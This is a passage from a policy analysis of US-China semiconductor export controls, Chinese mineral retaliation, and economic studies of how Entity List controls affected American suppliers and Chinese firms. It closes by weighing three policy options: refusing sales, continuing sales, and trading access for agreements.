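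The dispute also provides a rare measurement of how long it takes to replace a lost supply. Nexperia's Dutch parent had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants. In August 2026, the Chinese unit said it had rebuilt its wafer supply inside China after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). By November, it said the local supply chain covered all its products, though it was still moving some of them over. The Chinese unit has reason to exaggerate its progress during a legal fight, but Nexperia partly confirms the claim in its lawsuit for $2 billion in damages. The suit alleges that Wingtech and the Chinese unit built a separate supply chain that competes with Nexperia, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

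Eleven months is a short time, but these chips are among the easiest to make, and China already had fabs that could make the wafers. That timeline would be a poor guide to how long China needs to replace high-bandwidth memory or a lithography scanner.

### Which American controls changed

| American control | What happened to it | Evidence that Chinese retaliation was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and memory controls, December 2024 | Still in force | None; the mineral ban did not reverse them |
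| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Washington reopened sales in July 2025 | Weak; only the timing fits |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended from November 2025 | Strong; part of the Busan exchange |
| Further chip limits, autumn 2026 | Postponed before the Shenzhen summit | Indirect; Trump wanted to avoid offending China |
| Controls on overseas data centres, November 2026 | In force since 19 November | None; Washington went ahead during the truce |

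The legal analysis *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (Mondaq, 2026) describes the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule as given in exchange for China's suspension of rare-earth restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security has never said so in its own notices. It gave no substantive reason when it renewed the suspension in November 2026, according to *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Tariffs and soybean purchases were part of the same deal, so nobody can tell whether the rare-earth concession alone would have secured the suspension.

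Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China while Chinese rare-earth exports were recovering, but the decision may have had another cause. Nvidia had been lobbying for its Chinese business, and the US government soon asked for a share of the revenue.

The postponement before Shenzhen looks more like diplomacy than fear of a shortage. When reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said it was unwise to insult China just before arriving, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same day, however, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, but a week later it extended the suspension of its mineral ban.

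China got Washington to suspend a broad new rule that had been in force for six weeks, but the older limits on advanced chips and machines stayed in place. Retaliation may also have discouraged American officials from proposing other controls, though decisions not to propose a rule leave little public evidence. The MATCH Act could be the next test of whether Chinese retaliation works. In April, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the act became law, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

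### Which side can hold out longer

China's threat to withhold minerals is strong today because foreign buyers hold small stocks and would need years to find other sources. The stocks are small largely because the buyers failed to prepare.

| What one side withholds | What the buyer has in hand | Time to replace it | Direct cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, from China | About nine weeks of American use | Probably a few years | Very low |
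| Rare-earth magnets, from China | Too little to prevent stoppages in 2025 | More than ten years on current plans | Low |
| Immersion scanners, from the Netherlands and Japan | About 340 machines | Two to five years in UBS's view, longer in others' | Much of ASML's revenue from China |
| EUV scanners, from the Netherlands | None | More than ten years | Almost nothing |
| AI chips, from the United States | A stock that quickly loses its share of the world total | Huawei covers part of the need | Low while other customers buy everything Nvidia makes |

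American companies had about 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025. New sources of gallium should be easier to find than new sources of magnets, because closed or idle plants outside China could still produce an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States uses. Schnebele lists new projects in five countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. Refining raw gallium to high purity is harder, because only one or two companies outside China make the necessary equipment, according to the IEA.

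Magnets are the more serious weakness. The IEA calculates that existing plants outside China, even after planned expansions, would meet less than a fifth of non-Chinese demand for magnets in 2035. Announced projects would narrow the gap but not close it. The agency puts the cost of a complete alternative supply at $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining.

Stockpiling would be far quicker. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of exposed rare-earth imports for a net operating cost of about $200 million. According to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026), the US government's plan for the 2025 financial year allowed it to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet material and 300 tonnes of rare-earth oxide. If governments build stockpiles, a Chinese ban would take months to hurt them, much as the scanners China already has protect it from a ban on new ones.

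The same agency warns that full use of China's October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the products that depend on these materials, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Beijing has never stopped all exports, and factories would use their remaining magnets for their most valuable products.

China gives up very little revenue when it withholds minerals. In 2025, the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $66 million of germanium metal and dioxide. The Big Five toolmakers, by comparison, receive $36 billion in annual revenue from China. The main harm to China comes later, from foreign tariffs and from customers who learn to do without its minerals. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to use less, and its rare-earth demand is now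 30% below the 2010 level. Concentration in rare-earth refining also fell slightly in 2025, as new American projects started and Malaysia increased production.

China can also target one member of the coalition. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Japan could retaliate by withholding photoresist and chipmaking tools, but its factories need Chinese magnets. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask Japan to bear more of the risk of Chinese retaliation to support a US policy.

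China probably has more leverage in a dispute that lasts a few months, because missing magnets can stop a factory within weeks, while a missing chipmaking scanner mostly delays expansion. AI chips are the main exception, since China would lose most of its share of the world's compute after a year without new ones. Over ten years, the United States and its allies are in a better position, provided that they pay to expand rare earth refining and magnet production. They already know how to do both, whereas China still has to work out how to mass-produce an EUV scanner.

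## Firm studies and forecasts: would tighter controls preserve the lead or shorten it?

Economic studies of earlier export controls found that American suppliers lost sales and many of their Chinese customers shrank. But Chinese firms that could make substitutes for the restricted goods did more research, so tighter controls might hold China back for some years and then help it catch up.

### What American suppliers lost

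*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines American companies whose Chinese customers were placed on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It covers 250 such cases between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers, mostly in electronics and industrial machinery. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all the suppliers together lost about $130 billion.

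Share prices reflect only what investors expect, so the economists also looked at company accounts. They compared each affected supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customers. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and their workforce 6.6% smaller than would be expected from the comparison firms. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave the affected suppliers smaller term loans and charged them more interest.

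The suppliers also cut more ties than the law required. They became 50–75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed firms. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

The comparison firms also sold to China, so the method can separate the effect of a listing from a general decline in US-China trade. But when the economists analyzed company accounts, they kept only cases in which a customer's first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This excluded 17 of the 156 cases and may make the damage look larger, though they report similar, less precise results with those cases included. The accounts also end in 2022, so they contain almost no evidence about the chip controls of October 2022 or the AI boom that followed.

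### Whether lost sales mean less research

Many opponents of tighter controls argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the affected suppliers' capital spending, but they did not report research spending.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) is a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants as few chip controls as possible. It uses a model to estimate that American firms would lose about $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. By this estimate, American firms would lose sales mainly to firms in allied countries, unless those firms also stopped selling to China.

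So far, research spending has not fallen. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compared 30 large chip and equipment companies by whether they had told investors that the controls affected them. Those that had spent 68% more on research in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, compared with 27% more for the others. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, both groups raised their spending by about 30%.

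The 68% rise doesn't show that the controls helped, because the affected companies were also the ones selling to AI data centres. Schumacher suggests the AI boom as an explanation. If the companies would have raised their research spending by 80% had they kept all their Chinese customers, the controls reduced their research budgets by about 7%, and Schumacher's figures would be the same. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, used a more formal comparison and found no significant effect on research spending. But with so few large companies in the industry, that method could easily miss a moderate effect.

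The risk is greater for toolmakers than for Nvidia. Licensed sales to China are a tiny part of Nvidia's revenue, while the Big Five toolmakers take in about $36 billion a year there, roughly a third of their revenue. If they spend an eighth of their revenue on research and cut that spending in proportion to lost sales, losing all their Chinese business would remove about $4.5 billion of research a year. Governments could afford to replace that money. The toolmakers would also keep their most advanced customers, such as TSMC, and Schumacher thinks these relationships helped sustain research after 2022.

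### How Chinese companies responded

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), by researchers at the American research organisation MITRE, compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies. After a listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, and employment 33% lower. The effects grew over five years. The study found no significant effect on solvency, but it included only companies with at least three years of accounts after the listing, so any that failed quickly are missing.

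The 58% could also overstate the damage, because the researchers could not see whether listed companies had moved business to new affiliates that were not on the list. A company that did so would see its own revenue fall, but its owners might lose little.

Shrinking companies do not necessarily do less research. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) found no significant change in research spending at listed companies between 2015 and 2022. Some earlier studies reported an increase, but they measured research spending as a share of total assets. If a company spends 10 million yuan on research and its assets fall from 100 million to 80 million, that share rises from 10% to 12.5% with no extra research. Hayakawa and Yang also found that the companies under the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies, which would reduce the harm from the controls.

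The quality of research may suffer more than its budget. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that 182 listed companies filed fewer and less important patents than similar companies. The entire decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that the listings did harm by ending collaboration rather than by causing a shortage of chips or machines. Companies that already had many patents lost less, so the strongest Chinese firms may be the hardest to hold back this way.

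The best evidence that controls encourage research comes from a 2007 US rule restricting goods that the Chinese military might use. US officials proposed restricting 77 categories in 2006, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

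The affected companies imported about 90% less of the restricted goods from the United States and 55% less from the world as a whole, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. The increase began within two years and came mainly from private companies.

Comparing two groups that both imported sensitive goods is a strong design, but officials chose the 18 categories based partly on whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, so the selection was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched the companies more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

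Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded even more strongly in relative terms. Their patent applications in the restricted fields more than quadrupled, from a tiny base of about one per company every 50 years to one every 11. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that had failed to develop a substitute might have lost its customers by then and dropped out of the data, so the estimate may be too high.

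Two other studies found a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones. Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024) found that sanctions hurt the targeted companies and their customers, while the targets' suppliers became more productive and more original. This fits what has happened in chipmaking, where SMIC, the target, remains far behind TSMC while its Chinese suppliers, toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, are growing fast.

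All these studies compare some Chinese companies with others. If a control leads Beijing to subsidise the whole chip industry, the comparison companies benefit too, so the results don't capture the full effect of the subsidies. For chips, that effect could matter more than anything the studies measure. Patents are also a poor measure of progress on machines as hard to build as scanners, because a company can patent hundreds of parts before it has a machine that a fab can use.

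### How earlier forecasts turned out

Critics of the 2007 rule predicted that China would buy the restricted goods from other countries or learn to make them. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the first prediction was mostly wrong and the second at least partly right.

Some years before the current controls, CSET judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, because it had too few skilled workers, the technology was difficult and established companies had advantages. That decade ends around 2030. The forecast has held so far, because nobody has shown that Shanghai Aishengna's immersion scanners work in mass production. It could still prove wrong if fabs start using the scanners for advanced chips.

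CSET also thought coordinated controls on lithography could keep China dependent on imported AI chips. But the allies kept selling most immersion scanners to China. CSET was right about what China could build itself, but Huawei still produced AI chips with foreign machines.

ASML's leaders have made different predictions about Chinese lithography. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said in January 2023 that China would eventually develop the machines it could not buy. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Both may be right, since China reportedly has an EUV prototype but is far from mass production. ASML's interests may also have shaped these statements, because the first supports letting the company sell to China and the second reassures its investors.

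SMIC still makes processors for Huawei's AI chips, so forecasts that the 2022 controls would cripple Chinese chipmaking were wrong. Forecasts that controls would galvanise the industry have been more accurate. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limited China's access in the short term but made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and united. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has more than doubled since 2021, but some of that increase would have happened anyway, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency a goal years before the controls.

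### Restricting more while substitutes are far off

The sponsors of the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act want to tighten controls now. Their best argument is that China can't soon replace immersion scanners or advanced memory, so it would lose most of its share of the world's fast-growing compute long before it could make enough chips itself. If the next few years decide who leads in AI, any scanners China builds in the 2030s would matter little.

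CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes that chips are now so scarce that each one sold to China is one fewer for American and allied companies, which gives Washington both more leverage and more reason to refuse sales. In 2024 and 2025, data centres were short mainly of electricity, but by 2026 the tightest limit was the supply of chips. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, and a new fab takes two to four years to build.

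Nvidia's behaviour supports this. When uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, the company moved production capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI and Google had already ordered. But TSMC makes Rubin with a newer process than the H200, so making fewer H200s frees up memory and packaging for Rubin more directly than it frees up production lines.

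Scarcity makes a threat to refuse chips more believable, but it also makes chips harder to offer in return for a concession, since American customers would have to wait longer. It is therefore more useful for denying chips than for bargaining with them. The advantage may also be temporary. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, though the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

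CNAS doesn't apply the argument to chipmaking equipment, where it is weaker. Demand elsewhere has replaced much of the toolmakers' Chinese business, but CNAS attributes the chip shortage largely to a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which fabs make chips. If TSMC has no clean-room space for another etching machine, it can't buy one that was meant for SMIC.

Older scanners would be especially hard to sell elsewhere because Chinese companies have been the main buyers and the leading foreign fabs have less use for these models. ASML could shift some of its workers and parts to newer models, but that takes time. It could not replace the income from servicing scanners in China.

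The equipment business also goes through booms and slumps. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and Chinese orders made up much of the difference. If the toolmakers had lost China in those years, they would have had few other buyers. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers failed to replace their lost customers, and that finding may therefore be a better guide to an ordinary year than the boom of 2026.

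The studies most strongly support tighter controls where all suppliers take part and Chinese substitutes are poor. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American companies supplying Chinese firms on US export-control lists earned more after those firms were listed, especially companies based in allied countries. This finding supports the sponsors' complaint about allied toolmakers better than the sales totals the sponsors cite. For etching and deposition machines, however, even a joint refusal to sell would send customers to Naura and AMEC, which are nearly ready to serve them.

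### Selling older products to keep buyers dependent

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. ASML has a similar interest in continuing to sell its older scanners. The strongest version of their argument is that companies rarely pay for a worse domestic product when they can buy a good foreign one. Nvidia's sales in China reduce Huawei's orders, and the profits fund the research that keeps Nvidia ahead.

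The 2007 rule is the best evidence for this view. The affected companies increased their research after they lost access to American goods, which implies that easy imports had held it back. But those were mostly private companies making their own decisions, whereas Beijing overruled companies that wanted to buy the H200. CNAS makes a similar objection, pointing out that the Chinese government already spends billions on domestic chips and that selling chips alone doesn't lock buyers in.

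Buying foreign equipment has not kept China from building its own toolmaking industry either. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese fabs bought record numbers of foreign machines, yet Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market more than quadrupled. That share might have risen faster under a complete ban.

The argument about research is also stronger for machines than for chips, because toolmakers earn a much larger share of their revenue in China. Yet selling China an old machine harms the American aim for longer than selling it an old chip, because a scanner can print AI processors for many years. ASML's best reply is that selling its scanners keeps Aishengna out of Chinese fabs, where a new toolmaker must test and improve its machines.

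### Trading access for agreements

A third policy would use the advantage to negotiate an agreement that lasts after China has its own scanners. For example, Trager and colleagues propose making chip exports depend on certified safety standards. The argument for this policy is that denial and sales both leave the United States with nothing once China no longer needs the goods, while an agreement on testing or inspecting AI systems could continue. The best time to negotiate is while China still needs what the United States and its allies can offer.

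The firm studies don't measure political concessions, so they can test this idea only indirectly. The large losses at listed companies suggest that relief from controls would be worth a lot to them. But subsidies shift some of those losses to the Chinese government, which was willing to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in storage. An offer would probably have to include something China values more, such as advanced memory, parts for its scanners or long-term access to better chips.

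Beijing would also have to believe that supply would continue. American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that the rules still allowed them to serve, so lifting a restriction might not bring those suppliers back. H20 orders did not recover in 2025, which suggests that Chinese buyers can be just as hard to win back. An agreement might therefore need to guarantee deliveries, which is harder for Washington to promise while American companies are short of chips.

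The Busan truce shows that the United States and China can bargain over export restrictions, but it covered minerals and the Affiliates Rule, not AI development. Any agreement that gave China more chips would also increase its computing power, and the United States could not take the chips back if China later broke its promises.

### The facts that divide them

The three policies rest on different guesses about how quickly China will replace foreign suppliers and how much tighter controls would speed this up. Suppose China would need ten years to make enough good AI chips if the allies kept selling to it, and six if they refused. The shares of the world's compute below are invented to show how the timing works.

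| Years from now | China's share if the allies sell | China's share if they refuse | Policy that leaves China with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10% | 4% | Refusing |
| 7–10 | 10% | 15% | Selling |
| After 10 | 15% | 15% | No difference |

Refusing to sell is better for the United States if compute matters most in the first six years, and worse if it matters most in the following four. If refusal speeds China up by one year instead of four, the case for selling nearly disappears. A four-year speedup also cuts the time available for an agreement from ten years to six, so a government that plans to negotiate should do so before tightening controls or soon after.

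Nobody has estimated how many years sooner China would catch up because of the controls. The 2007 study found a response within two years, but it measured patents on much simpler goods. Forecasts of when China will mass-produce immersion scanners differ by years, which may be more than any effect of the controls.

The table also assumes that lost sales don't slow the allies' progress. If toolmakers did a tenth less research and progressed a tenth more slowly as a result, they would need ten years to make nine years' progress. China could then catch up about a year sooner, even if its own engineers worked no faster. Schumacher's figures show little sign of such a slowdown, but they cover a boom period, and no public study has examined toolmakers separately.

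Of these facts, when compute will matter most is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how AI develops. Someone who expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within a few years has good reason to support refusing sales now and accepting stronger Chinese toolmakers later. A person expecting AI to spread through the economy over decades should worry more about who makes chipmaking equipment in 2040.
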